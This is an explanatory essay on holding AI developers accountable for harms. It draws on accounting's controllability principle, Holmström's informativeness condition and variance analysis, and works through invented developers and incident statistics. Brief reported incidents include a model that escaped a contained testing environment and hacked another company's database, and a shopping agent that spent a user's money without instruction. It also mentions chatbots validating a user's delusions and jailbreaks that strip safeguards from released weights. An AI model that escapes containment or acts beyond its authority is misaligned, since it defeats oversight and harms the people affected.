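# Holding AI developers accountable for safety failures they could and could not control

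## Developers, harms and those who judge them

An AI developer is a company that trains an AI model and decides whether and how to release it. When the model harms someone, a court, regulator or auditor may have to decide how far the developer is to blame and how far the harm was due to bad luck or someone else. Two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, show why this is difficult. Each builds a general-purpose chatbot. They use much the same data, run the same safety tests, fix the problems they find and release within a month of each other. Their models are about equally likely to give a dangerous answer to a person in crisis. In the first year, a user acts on such an answer from Alder's chatbot and is seriously injured, while Birch has no such case.

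Should anyone treat the two companies differently? They made the same choices, and Alder had no more control than Birch over who would type what. But a person is in hospital, and the advice came from Alder's model. The example also assumes that the two companies took equal care. In a real case, no judge starts out knowing this, and somebody has to find it out, usually after the injury and often from the developer's own records.

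### What the developer decides

Taking care involves many decisions for a developer. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Ramakrishnan traces these decisions for foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems, from the first data set to the last correction.

The developer first assembles data, mostly text from the internet and, increasingly, text generated by other models. It then picks an architecture, the overall layout of the calculation, and runs a learning algorithm to set the model's weights, the vast array of numbers that turn an input into an output. The algorithm feeds in part of a sentence, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. No engineer chooses the weights. Ramakrishnan points out that a conventional program is the product of its programmers' conscious choices,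 while a modern model is largely opaque to human understanding. The developer therefore has much more control over the training procedure than over the model's behaviour.

The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on examples of good answers or rewarding it for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Fine-tuning makes the model more useful, and can also make it less likely to give advice on making weapons, for example.

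Developers test a model to find out whether their safety measures worked. Capability evaluations measure what the model can do, and propensity evaluations measure how often it does something undesirable, such as encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts. Both are known to be incomplete. A little extra training or added software can improve a model's performance substantially, so people may discover the most effective ways to elicit dangerous behaviour only after release.

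The developer can put safeguards around the model, including monitoring for suspicious requests, checks on age or professional identity, and defences against "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that the best-protected models were taking longer to jailbreak for some kinds of request. It had still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Ramakrishnan cites that finding and reasonably concludes that these safeguards are decidedly imperfect but still give substantial protection.

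The choice of how to release a model probably does more than any other single decision to determine what the developer can still do afterwards. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through a website or a programming interface. It can still monitor use, retrain the model, suspend accounts, or steer a user in distress towards help. In an open release, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download. Anyone with modest technical skill can then remove the safeguards, and the developer can neither monitor the copies nor correct them. Open release also has advantages, some of them for safety, since outside researchers can study the weights directly. A developer can also give some parties access before others. Anthropic gave one powerful model to custodians of critical infrastructure, among others, before releasing it more broadly.

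Most of the harms at issue are deployment harms, meaning injury or loss that an AI system causes in real use. But a developer's decisions can also hurt people before deployment. Thieves may steal poorly guarded weights, and in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked into another company's database. Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that incidents with AI agents have intensified the European debate over who is responsible for harm during testing.

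### What deployers and users decide

A deployer is a business or person that builds the model into a product or uses it, such as a bank that runs a customer-service bot or a school that marks essays with the model. The deployer chooses the model's job, its standing instructions, the tools and accounts it can use, and whether a person checks its work. Some deployers also fine-tune their own copy through the developer's interface, which can remove safeguards that the developer trained in.

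The EU's AI Act gives deployers of high-risk systems duties of their own. Under the text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, they must appoint competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it runs. They must also make sure that input data are relevant and representative, but only "to the extent the deployer exercises control over the input data". Limiting a duty to what someone controls is a very old idea in accounting.

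Users also have choices. Here, a user is someone who uses an AI system privately and non-professionally, which the EU AI Act excludes from its definition of a deployer (*Article 3*, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Users decide what to ask, what to believe and how to act on the answers, and a few work hard at jailbreaking. How much they decide varies. In early 2025 OpenAI's Operator, an agent that could shop online, spent $31 of a journalist's money on eggs, although no instruction warranted the purchase. The journalist had chosen to give the agent access to a credit card. OpenAI had built the agent and was running it, so it was both developer and deployer, as it is with ChatGPT.

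### Court, regulator, auditor

Courts act when someone sues. They settle one dispute at a time, and can make the parties hand over evidence and order the defendant to pay damages to the injured party. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reviews thirteen complaints against the company in October, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. Tech Justice Law (2026), which filed three suits that month, alleges that OpenAI's negligence led to the death of a 15-year-old. Families with similar claims are before a court in San Francisco. As of 1 December, they did not know whether the law could hold the developer responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. A 2025 California statute bars defendants from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously.

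A court hears about Alder because someone was injured. Nobody will sue Birch, which did the same things without injuring anyone, so a court has no reason to examine its conduct.

A regulator can look at both, because it writes rules and enforces them without waiting for a victim. The EU's AI Act bans nine practices, including harmful manipulation and social scoring, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page also lists high-risk uses, such as scoring exams or running safety components in transport. The United States has much less regulation of this kind. Ramakrishnan calls its oversight of foundation models "anemic" and concludes that for now the job falls largely to tort law, under which people sue for injuries.

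An auditor examines and reports but cannot award money or, on its own authority, stop a release. Its influence therefore depends on what customers, regulators or courts do with the report, and on how much access it had to the model. An auditor that can only send prompts to a closed model generally cannot study how the model works inside, so its finding of "no problem" is weaker evidence.

### Blame, compensation and learning

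People who ask whether Alder "should be held accountable" may want to assign blame, compensate the injured person, or learn what to change. Blame depends on conduct, so if Alder and Birch acted the same way, they deserve the same verdict, and the injury matters only insofar as it reveals something about Alder's care that nobody had noticed. Compensation is for the injured person, who needs money from somewhere, and Birch has injured no one. If the purpose is to learn, Birch has as much to fix as Alder because both models share the weakness, although the evidence is in Alder's logs.

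The purposes can also conflict. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of damages discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, when everyone else currently relies heavily on them to do so. A rule that is good at compensating victims may therefore make it harder to find out what went wrong. Deterrence, which much legal writing treats as a main aim of liability, falls under more than one of these purposes, since a company may take more care for fear of being found at fault or of having to pay damages.

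These arguments often involve two legal rules. Negligence is causing harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would have taken. The injured person has to prove that there was a lapse, that they were injured and that the lapse caused the injury. Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm caused, however careful the defendant was, so the injured person does not have to prove that anybody was careless.

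If Alder and Birch were both careful enough, Alder owes nothing in negligence but pays under strict liability. If both fell short, Alder pays under either rule, while Birch, though equally careless, still pays nothing because nobody has a claim against it. Luck therefore affects what a developer pays even under negligence, which is supposed to depend on fault.

Liability rules vary by jurisdiction. In the United States, on Ramakrishnan's reading, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly covers AI developers. The EU has a form of strict liability for defective products, and now counts software as a product. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* explains that a claimant must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. The new regime covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, according to Product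 Law Perspective (2026).

### The manager in the factory

Accountants faced a version of the Alder problem long before AI existed. *The Application of the Controllability Principle and Managers’ Responses* (Fischer, 2010) traces it to the American railroads, whose head offices had to judge managers working hundreds of miles away. The practice that developed is called responsibility accounting. Lumen Learning's *Controllable Costs* defines it as breaking down a firm's results and evaluating each manager on the items they have the authority to influence.

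A sweet factory will do as an example. OpenStax's *8.2 Compute and Evaluate Materials Variances* imagines a firm called Connie's Candy, which expects each box to take 0.25 pounds of ingredients at $7.00 a pound, or $1.75. In the event a box takes 0.50 pounds at $9.00 a pound, or $4.50. The overspend is $2.75, and it has two parts:

- Too much material: 0.25 extra pounds at the expected $7.00 comes to $1.75.
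- A higher price: $2.00 extra on each of 0.50 pounds comes to $1.00.

The firm holds the production manager responsible for the $1.75, because that manager runs the floor where the waste happened, but not for the $1.00, because the market or the supplier set the price. The purchasing manager is usually responsible for the price, according to McGraw Hill's *Standard Costs and Variances*. Even the $1.75 is only a reason to ask questions, since it can come from carelessness or from a bad estimate of how much a box should need.

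Textbooks sometimes hold managers responsible for what they cannot control. In an exercise from UTA's *Management Control Systems and Responsibility Accounting*, a supplier delivers a part late and the company incurs a $30,000 penalty. The model answer charges the penalty to the purchasing department, which was responsible for having the parts on time, even though its manager may have done everything possible. Real firms seem to do the same. Fischer lists several studies in which companies rarely applied the rule that people should answer only for what they control.

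The comparison between managers and AI developers is weakest where accounting theory relies on contracts. Economists who write about managers treat the firm as a web of contracts and ask what terms would lead a manager to act in the owners' interest. The manager agreed to the job, knows roughly how the evaluation works, draws a salary, and can ask for more pay or leave if the scheme exposes them to too much luck. The victim of an AI harm usually has no contract with the developer. A user may have accepted terms of service without negotiating them, but a bystander has not agreed to anything. Ramakrishnan discusses a case in which the bystander is a psychotic user's mother. A chatbot validates the user's belief that she is plotting to kill him, and he then kills her. A suit filed against OpenAI in December 2025 makes similar allegations.

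This changes the consequences of excusing someone. When Connie's Candy excuses the production manager for the price rise, the firm's owners bear the $1.00, and they chose to be in the sweet business and stand to gain from a good year. When a court excuses Alder because the injury was bad luck, the injured person bears the loss and has no prospect of a later gain to offset it. A developer's lack of control may therefore be a sound reason to withhold blame without settling who should pay. The factory also has the advantage of a standard, 0.25 pounds, that was written down before production began. There is no agreed figure for how many dangerous answers a careful developer's chatbot should give.

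The comparison holds up much better inside the developer, because the people there have contracts with those who evaluate them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has companies allocate four responsibilities among their staff and governing bodies: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that whoever holds these responsibilities must get the money, people, information and computing power to carry them out. Charles Perkins, who ran the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad, likewise argued in 1885 that a company that holds a manager responsible for results must give him "pretty full power over the property" that produces them.

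## What it means for a result to be controllable

Connie's Candy held the production manager responsible for the wasted ingredients and the purchasing manager responsible for the price rise. This split follows the controllability principle, which is that evaluators should judge people only on results they can control. In a 1965 work on judging the heads of divisions, the accounting scholar Solomons called it "almost a self-evident proposition". The principle is justified partly by fairness and partly by motivation, since managers have little to gain from working harder when their scores depend mostly on luck. Fischer adds that leaving out what managers cannot control is supposed to measure their performance more reliably.

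*Noncontrollable Costs and Responsibility Accounting* (1985) quotes the accounting theorist Baiman, who observed that the controllability principle refers to factors a person controls, while people usually apply it to outcomes the person affects. For example, the head of a division controls its prices but only affects its profit, which also depends on customers and rivals. The same article describes a case that fits neither version, in which division managers answer for capacity costs over which they have no control at all.

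### Three readings, one injury

Fischer sorts the definitions in the literature into a traditional one and two revisions, one based on influence and the other on information. In practice they work as three different tests:

- **Strict reading:** a party controls a result if its own choices settle it.
- **Influence reading:** it is enough that the party's choices make the result noticeably more or less likely.
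- **Evidence reading:** a result counts if it adds evidence about what the party did, whether or not the party had any power over it.

Suppose a regulator is considering the injury to Alder's user and knows four facts. Suppose also that a developer's care affects how often its chatbot gives dangerous answers, but not how badly people hurt themselves when they follow one.

| Fact | Did Alder determine it? | Could Alder influence it? | Is it evidence about Alder's care? |
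|---|---|---|---|
| How many crisis conversations Alder tested before release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A user suffered an injury | No | Yes | Yes, unless better evidence already covers it |
| The injury was severe | No | No | No, once the regulator knows there was an injury |
| How often Birch's chatbot gives dangerous answers | No | No | Yes, because Birch faced the same conditions |

On the strict reading, Alder would never be accountable for an injury, because a user always acts between the answer and the harm. That might suit someone who wants to judge conduct alone, but it ignores the injury that prompted the scrutiny. The influence reading is closer to how managers think. In research by Giraud and others, managers accepted partial influence as sufficient for accountability. They thought it unfair to answer for another unit's actions but regarded managing some outside risks as part of the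 job. The weakness of this reading is that it doesn't specify how much influence is enough. A developer has some influence over almost everything its users do, so somebody has to set a threshold.

The evidence reading avoids that problem because it has an exact test, which comes from economics.

### Holmström's condition

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied an owner who hires a worker and cannot see how hard the worker tries. The outcome depends on both effort and luck. If the owner pays a flat wage, the worker has no reason to make an effort. If pay depends on the outcome, the worker also bears the risk of bad luck and wants compensation for it. Holmström asked whether pay should also depend on a second piece of information that the owner can get for free.

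Holmström argues that the owner should use the new information if it reveals something about the worker's effort that the outcome does not, and otherwise ignore it. This rule applies whether or not the worker controls the thing measured.

Suppose that a careful developer has a 10% chance of causing an injury in a year and a careless one has a 30% chance. The careless developer is then three times as likely to cause an injury. This ratio, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly an injury suggests carelessness. Suppose also that half of all injuries are severe, however much care the developer took. The careful developer then has a 5% chance of causing a severe injury, and the careless one has a 15% chance. The ratio is still three, so a judge who learns that the injury was severe learns nothing more about whether the developer was careful.

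Next, suppose that the chatbot's safety filter runs on a cloud provider's machines, which sometimes fail in ways that no customer can prevent. For the careful developer, 8 of the 10 percentage points come from injuries during these outages and 2 from injuries at other times. For the careless developer, 8 of the 30 points come from injuries during outages and 22 from injuries at other times. An injury during an outage is therefore equally likely with either developer and is no evidence of carelessness, while an injury at any other time is eleven times as likely with the careless one. A judge who refused to hear about the outage because the developer could not control it would have to treat every injury as three times as likely with the careless developer. That would be too harsh on a developer whose chatbot caused an injury during an outage and too lenient on one whose chatbot caused an injury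 at another time.

In symbols, let x be the outcome, y the extra signal and a the effort or care that nobody can see. Write f(x, y | a) for the probability of getting x and y together at a given level of care. The signal y is worthless if this probability splits into two factors:

f(x, y | a) = g(x | a) · h(x, y)

Only g depends on care, and g does not involve y. The split works for severity, where g is 10% or 30%, depending on care, and h is one half. No such split exists for the outage, because care makes no difference to injuries during outages but a large difference at other times. When the split exists, statisticians call x a sufficient statistic, meaning that x alone gives as much information about a as x and y together.

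The reason pay should follow this rule is visible in a simplified version that Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives for a worker who chooses between high and low effort. The best pay s(x) for the outcome x satisfies

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)]

Here u′ is the satisfaction the worker gets from a little more money. It falls as pay rises, so the left side rises with pay. λ and μ are positive constants, and f_L and f_H are the probabilities of the outcome under low and high effort. On the right side, only the ratio f_L/f_H varies with the outcome. Pay is above its base level when the outcome is more likely under high effort, and below it when the outcome is more likely under low effort. If a signal y becomes available, the ratio becomes f_L(x, y)/f_H(x, y). If this ratio does not change with y, pay should not depend on y either.

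Holmström also proved the converse: any informative signal, however noisy, lets the owner draw up a contract that is better for both sides, provided the signal costs nothing to collect and use. If the signal is very noisy, the owner can give it a very small weight, which improves incentives while adding almost no risk for the worker.

Holmström's own example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs. The repairman maintains all but one of its parts. Suppose that, with proper effort, those parts last ten weeks on average, and that the machine stops in week five. If one of the repairman's parts failed, the failure counts as −0.05 in Holmström's formulas and pay falls below the base level. If the other part failed, it counts as +0.05 and pay rises above the base level. The other part's failure is mild evidence of good work, because the repairman's parts had all run for five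 weeks without failing. Likewise, if a cloud outage causes a developer's first incident after a year of heavy use, the year without incidents counts in the developer's favour.

In his Nobel lecture, Holmström proposes interpreting the controllability principle to mean that pay should be based on the most informative measure available, which may well include things the person cannot control.

Only part of this applies to a court. In Holmström's model, the owner sets pay as if inferring the worker's effort, yet already knows how hard the worker will try because the contract makes that effort worthwhile. Holmström himself calls this surprising. A court, by contrast, has designed no contract and does not know whether Alder was careful. The factoring condition still applies because it is only a statement about evidence, but the claim that both sides gain from every informative signal does not,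 because Alder and the injured user never agreed on how to share risk. Even for contracts, that claim needs qualification. Holmström's proof uses a mathematical shortcut that checks only small changes in effort, and *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that his condition can fail where the shortcut does. A signal that passes a stricter version of the test still has value in all but a few coincidental cases.

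A more practical worry is that the condition takes the signal as given. Before becoming an economist, Holmström worked for the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom, collecting data from factories for a planning model that would guide investment. The factory staff wanted to know which numbers would get their plans funded, and he came to doubt the data. A developer's internal test results are highly informative while nothing depends on them, but the developer has a reason to choose easier tests once the results are used to reach a verdict.

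### Useless control and useful luck

Antle and Demski (1988) brought this reasoning into accounting in *The Controllability Principle in Responsibility Accounting*. In the ordinary sense, managers control a measure if their actions change the probabilities of its values. Under Antle and Demski's refinement, conditional controllability, those actions must still change the probabilities after evaluators have accounted for all the other information they have.

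A measure can fail the ordinary test of controllability and pass the refined one. For example, a developer's care does not change how often its cloud provider has an outage, but it does change the share of injuries that happen during outages, which is 80% if the developer is careful and about 27% if it is careless. An evaluation of the developer after an injury should therefore consider whether there was an outage.

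A developer can also influence a result that adds nothing to what a regulator already knows. Suppose that a regulator has complete logs and has counted every dangerous answer Alder's chatbot gave, and that about one such answer in a hundred leads to a complaint. Alder can reduce complaints by taking more care, because the chatbot will then give fewer dangerous answers. But once the regulator has the full count, any remaining variation in the number of complaints is due to chance. If the logs were missing, the complaints would be useful again. Nobody can therefore draw up a permanent list of measures to include in an evaluation, because the usefulness of each depends on what else the evaluator knows.

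Later researchers found exceptions even to the refined test. In *The Controllability Principle in Responsibility Accounting*, Arya, Glover and Radhakrishnan (2007) examined two people who come up with ideas together and then implement them separately. Both conditionally control the team's result, but it can be best to leave that result out of their evaluations. If getting people to work hard on implementation requires very strong incentives, those incentives also motivate them to come up with good ideas, so a team bonus adds nothing.

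Arya and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which an employee's pay depends on something the employer controls. This can make sense when both sides might shirk. For example, an AI company could promise its safety team computing power and agree to pay the team extra if the company fails to deliver it. The team does not control the delivery, but having to pay extra gives the company a reason to keep its promise.

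Schwartz, Spires and Young (2017), in *A teaching note on the controllability “Principle” and performance measurement*, look at work done in stages, such as preparing parts before final assembly. If preparation matters a great deal to the finished product, and the firm can measure the finished product reasonably well, it may not need a separate measure of preparation, because rewarding good products already rewards good preparation. This holds even if the separate measure is free and gives information about preparation that is available nowhere else.

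An AI developer has a similar early stage, in which staff filter dangerous material out of the training data. But the argument of Schwartz and colleagues depends on measuring the finished product well, and tests of finished models are known to miss problems, so measuring the filtering separately is probably still worthwhile in AI. All these exceptions also concern which measures to base pay on. A measure that is redundant in a bonus scheme may still be what an investigator needs to find the stage where something went wrong.

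Evaluating people on results they cannot control may help them learn. Zureich argues in *The (un)controllability principle* that people who concentrate on their goals take in only the information that seems relevant to those goals. Making them answer for something outside their control, such as a peer's performance, gives them a reason to study it. A decision-making experiment supported this theory. On this view, a developer that answers only for its own incidents may learn too little from other developers' incidents.

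### A boundary that moved in Sweden

In *What Is This Thing Called Controllability?*, Chua, Graaf and Kraus (2026) follow an organisation's attempt, over several years, to write the controllability principle into its rules. Swedish municipalities run schools, elderly care and other services, and since 2007 many have compared the quality of their services using a shared set of about 40 indicators. By 2017, almost 260 of the country's 290 municipalities took part. The researchers interviewed managers of the system and 63 municipal staff, most of them "quality controllers" responsible for the figures, and observed 80 hours of meetings.

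Politicians had asked for the system so that they could talk to citizens about the state of their municipality as a whole. It therefore contained two kinds of indicator. "Managing indicators" covered things the municipality could change, and "information indicators" covered things people wanted to know about whether or not the municipality could change them. After ten years, many quality controllers were frustrated that bad results led to no improvement. In 2017 a new management team added a design rule that indicators a municipality could influence only modestly, or not at all, should play only a minor part.

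The rule set off a long argument that the team had not expected. At a meeting in April 2018, some of the roughly eighty quality controllers welcomed it because teachers and care workers ignored figures they could do nothing about. Others objected that citizens care about many things a municipality does not control. The management team went ahead and adopted a narrow reading of the rule. It replaced more than ten indicators, dropping citizens' employment and health and adding service costs and waiting times. The system had previously reported school results for all pupils living in a municipality. It now reported only those for pupils at schools the municipality ran, which left out children at private schools or at schools across the municipal border.

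A year later the definition of what was controllable widened again, because the quality controllers had noticed that they controlled more than they had assumed, especially over several years. They could put pressure on contractors, work with local companies and choose how to respond to a new law. They voted by a clear majority to report school results both ways.

Later the same day they turned to climate change, refugee integration and other social problems, and took a narrower view of what a municipality could control. One participant, whose municipality had two motorways running through it, asked whether it was supposed to close them to improve its carbon dioxide figure. The participants rejected that indicator and many others. The system later gained indicators of a kind that a former manager of the system called "pretty boring". A measure of food waste in the municipality's own kitchens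 came in 2020, and by 2024 there were two more, for organic food and fossil-free cars in municipal services.

Each new indicator had to concern a large public problem, and the municipality had to have direct control over the number. Large public problems have many causes, controlled by many different parties, so the only indicators that met both requirements described the municipality's own vehicles and canteens. Chua and colleagues point out that the organisers could still say in public that the system covered the environment, which made the gap between the indicators and the larger problem harder to see.

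This is one voluntary system in one country, and it compared organisations without setting anyone's pay. A broad boundary also has drawbacks. *What is controllability in municipality governance?*, the Stockholm School of Economics' summary of the study, mentions the frustration of professionals who feel accountable for things beyond their control. But the older arrangement had accommodated both demands for ten years by labelling some figures as information and holding no one accountable for them.

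### What a narrow boundary would hide in AI safety

A developer that reported only what it directly controls could publish plenty of good figures, such as the number of tests run, the number of staff trained and the hours taken to fix a reported jailbreak, but all of these could improve every year while more people came to harm.

Many people use a developer's model through products that other companies have built on it. If the developer counted only incidents in its own app, its safety record would leave these people out, like the missing pupils, even though the same weights produced the answers. It would also leave out anyone harmed by a copy that someone else had altered. No single developer controls how much fraud AI makes possible across an economy, or how many people rely on chatbots in place of a doctor, so on a narrow reading of "controllable", nobody would report on either.

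Some of these figures may be useless for deciding who is to blame, which is a reason to leave them out of that decision. The old Swedish labels show that an organisation can do this and still collect the figures. If it stops collecting them, it loses the means of noticing that it has drawn the boundary between controllable and uncontrollable results in the wrong place.

We also can't expect developers and regulators to agree on the boundary just by looking at the facts. In the four experiments in *Superior-Subordinate Divergence in Controllability Judgments*, Gay, Jackson and colleagues found that superiors and subordinates could disagree about how controllable an outcome was even when its actual controllability stayed the same. Evaluators also treat luck inconsistently. Chua and colleagues cite a study by Bol and Smith in which superiors made allowances for bad luck but did not take back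 credit for good luck. Such evaluators would judge Birch favorably because, by luck, it injured nobody.

### Control on which date?

The Swedish quality controllers found that they controlled more when they looked several years ahead, and the same is true looking back. What a party controls depends on the date one picks. With AI models, a result can be entirely within a party's control at one date and entirely outside it at another.

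Whether a developer controlled a result can depend more on which date we consider than on which reading of control we use. Suppose Alder posts its model's weights for anyone to download, and two years later a stranger strips out the safeguards and uses a copy to hurt somebody. Alder has no control over that copy on the day of the injury, so it would not be answerable for the injury even under the generous influence reading. But when it released the model, it had complete control over whether to post the weights, so it is answerable for that decision even under the strict reading.

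The day of the decision is the better date for judging what a developer could control. If evaluators looked only at the day of the injury, developers would have an incentive to give up control, because doing so would reduce their responsibility. A developer that kept its model on its own servers, with logs and an off switch, would be responsible for more harm than one that kept none of these, because it could still have prevented that harm.

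An evaluator who judges Alder as of the time of release also cannot fairly expect it to have known about a method of misuse that somebody invented a year later and no expert had foreseen. But Alder did know that it could never recall the weights or enforce its safeguards, and a careful developer would have taken that into account. Alder could, for instance, have run the model on its own servers for six months and watched what people did with it before posting the weights.

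Open release is not careless in itself, since a developer may reasonably judge that the benefits outweigh the risk. But the developer chose to release weights that it could not recall, so it cannot use its inability to recall them as an excuse.

After a closed release, Alder still controls whether its chatbot keeps running. It makes that decision anew each month, with new user reports to consider, and an answer it could not have foreseen in March may be a known fault by June. After an open release, Alder has fewer decisions left to make, but it can still publish a warning when it learns of a danger and choose whether to post the next version.

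## Dividing a bad result into its causes

A developer's safety record for a year combines the effects of its own care, other people's choices and luck in one number. Accountants have a method for separating these effects. They call the gap between an actual result and the standard for it a variance, and they divide the variance by revising the standard in steps. At each step, they ask what the standard would have been if whoever set it had known one more fact about the year ahead. The amount the standard changes is the part of the variance that this fact explains.

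### Restating the standard for volume

The easiest correction is for volume. In *Variance Analysis*, Masschelein describes a small recruiting agency in China whose owner expected to fill 250 jobs and make a profit of 100,000 yuan. The agency filled 225 jobs and made 40,000. Masschelein recalculates the budget for 225 jobs, keeping every planned price and cost, and gets a profit of 60,000. Accountants call this a flexible budget. So 40,000 yuan of the shortfall came from filling fewer jobs, and the other 20,000 came from other causes, mainly lower fees.

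As with the wasted ingredients at Connie's Candy, the arithmetic does not show the cause. Rivals may have been tougher than the owner expected, employers may have been hiring less, or her sales staff may have tried less hard because their bonus was too small.

### Restating it for conditions nobody could have known

A flexible budget adjusts for actual volume but keeps every other assumption, even outdated ones. In *A New Framework for Capacity Costing and Inventory Variance Analysis*, Yahya-Zadeh (2011) describes a hypothetical firm with two similar products, X and Y. The firm expected each unit of X to contribute $22 to profit and each unit of Y $20, so it planned to sell more of X. During the year these figures changed to $20.50 and $21, and the firm sensibly shifted some sales to Y. But a flexible budget still uses the $22 figure for X, so managers who respond to the market can look worse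 than managers who stick to an outdated plan.

Yahya-Zadeh would instead recalculate the whole plan at the end of the year, using the latest information, and credits Demski's *An accounting system structured on a linear programming model* (1967) with bringing this idea into accounting. Linear programming calculates the best plan within fixed limits, such as the labour hours available.

A McGraw Hill textbook glossary gives the usual terms. Managers set an ex ante standard before the period starts, using the best information they have. They set an ex post standard afterwards, which can represent the best performance achievable in the conditions the firm actually met. The planning variance is the difference between the two standards, and the operating variance is the difference between the ex post standard and the actual result.

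Cordwell (2009), in *Measuring Planning*, gives the example of Lowland Skiing, which expected to pay $5 a kilogram for artificial snow. New technology lowered the world price to $4.85, and the firm's buyers negotiated $4.75. The buyers deserve credit for ten cents of the saving. The other fifteen cents are a planning variance, because the firm did not control the technology.

Restating a standard can also expose poor performance. In Dunn's *Standard Costing*, workers at an animal-feed maker took 16,632 hours to produce a quarter's output, 308 fewer than the original standard allowed. But the firm had improved its machines during the quarter, which meant the job should have taken only 16,170 hours, 462 fewer than the workers took. Similarly, if a much better defence against jailbreaks becomes available to every developer in June, we should then expect fewer incidents from a careful developer.

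An ex post standard can be too strict for assigning blame. If somebody invents a defence in December, the best achievable record with hindsight would include using it since January. When assigning blame, an evaluator should count each new danger or remedy only from the day a careful developer could have known about it.

Baiman and Demski (1980), in *Variance Analysis Procedures as Motivational Devices*, found that splitting a variance helps to motivate people only if the parts relate differently to their behaviour. This is close to Holmström's condition, since splitting it adds nothing if each part gives the same evidence about effort.

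### Twenty-six incidents

Cedar, another imaginary developer, plans for 100 million conversations in a year. It estimates that even with reasonable care, one conversation in ten million will lead to a serious incident, so its standard is 10 incidents. It actually has 160 million conversations and 26 incidents. During the year, someone discovers a new attack on chatbots that no developer could have blocked. Averaged over the year, the attack raises the rate of unavoidable incidents from 0.10 to 0.125 per million conversations.

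| Standard | Calculation | Expected incidents | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 million at 0.10 per million | 10 | |
| Restated for volume | 160 million at 0.10 per million | 16 | 6 |
| Restated for the attack as well | 160 million at 0.125 per million | 20 | 4 |

Volume explains six of the 16 extra incidents and the attack explains four. Cedar's operating variance is the remaining six.

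The split between volume and the attack depends on the order of the steps. If Cedar had restated for the attack first, at the planned 100 million conversations, the attack would have accounted for 2.5 incidents and the extra volume for 7.5. Cordwell prefers to calculate planning variances at actual volume, as in the table, because this better shows their effect on the business. The remainder is six incidents in either order.

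The volume step also assumes that the extra 60 million conversations were like the others. If many of them came from teenagers or from people asking for medical advice, the risk per conversation may have differed, and Cedar would need a separate rate for each group.

### Could the six be chance?

A standard of 20 incidents a year is an average, so a careful developer will have more in some years and fewer in others. When many conversations each have a tiny, independent chance of causing an incident, the yearly total follows a Poisson distribution. If the mean is 20, a careful developer in Cedar's position would have 26 or more incidents in about 11% of years. Real incidents also tend to cluster, because one user posts a jailbreak and others copy it, so chance probably produces bad years more often than that.

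Most of the apparent case against Cedar comes from using the wrong standard. A mean of 16 incidents a year would produce 26 or more in only 1.3% of years, while the original mean of 10 would do so in about one year in 57,000.

But the 11% does not show that Cedar was careful. If a careless developer in the same conditions would average 30 incidents, it would be about 1.7 times as likely as a careful one to have exactly 26, so Cedar's record is weak evidence of carelessness.

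According to Koehler's *An Evaluation of Conventional and Statistical Methods of Accounting Variance Control* (1967), accountants commonly ignored chance and treated any variance of 10% as significant. A regulator who investigated every developer more than 10% above a standard of 20 would investigate a careful developer in 28% of years. Koehler tested several statistical rules on an invented set of 1,000 performances, and all of them gave better control overall than the 10% rule.

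Koehler distinguishes two errors: investigating when only chance is at work, and failing to investigate when something is wrong. Reducing one increases the other. If a regulator acts only on totals that a careful developer would reach less than 5% of the time, its threshold is 29 incidents. A careless developer that averages 30 will stay below that in about 40% of years.

The right threshold depends on what happens when a result crosses it. *Rules for Investigating Cost Variances* argues for weighing the cost of an investigation against the benefit of finding and correcting the cause. Reading the logs of 26 serious incidents is a small burden compared with another year of similar injuries. A regulator should therefore investigate Cedar's record, even though the six extra incidents are far from proving carelessness.

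The logs may also show a pattern that can't be seen in the yearly total. Koehler warned that good and bad performances can cancel out in a summary report. If Cedar's expected 20 incidents were spread evenly over the year, it would have between one and two a month. Suppose eight of the 26 actual incidents occurred in the month after a model update. Chance alone would produce eight or more incidents in any particular month only about one time in 3,000, so the update would be an obvious possible cause.

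Chance also matters less for larger developers. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If Cedar had ten times as many conversations, with 260 incidents against a standard of 200, the excess would still be 30%, but the probability of at least that many incidents occurring by chance would be less than one in 10,000.

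### Ten years without a disaster

These methods need a fair number of incidents, and there may be no disasters to count. Suppose a careful firm has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a careless one has a 3% chance. The careful firm's 1% is its residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all reasonable precautions. The chance of getting through ten years without a disaster is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, for the careful firm and 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, for the careless one.

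Ten years without a disaster are therefore only about 1.2 times as likely with the careful firm as with the less careful one. It would take about 113 disaster-free years for that ratio to reach ten, and AI developers replace their models far more often than that.

A disaster is stronger evidence of carelessness, but still not conclusive. In any given year, a disaster is three times as likely at the careless firm as at the careful one. But if only one firm in ten is careless, a firm that has had a disaster is still 75% likely to be careful, so a judge who treats disasters as proof of carelessness would usually be wrong.

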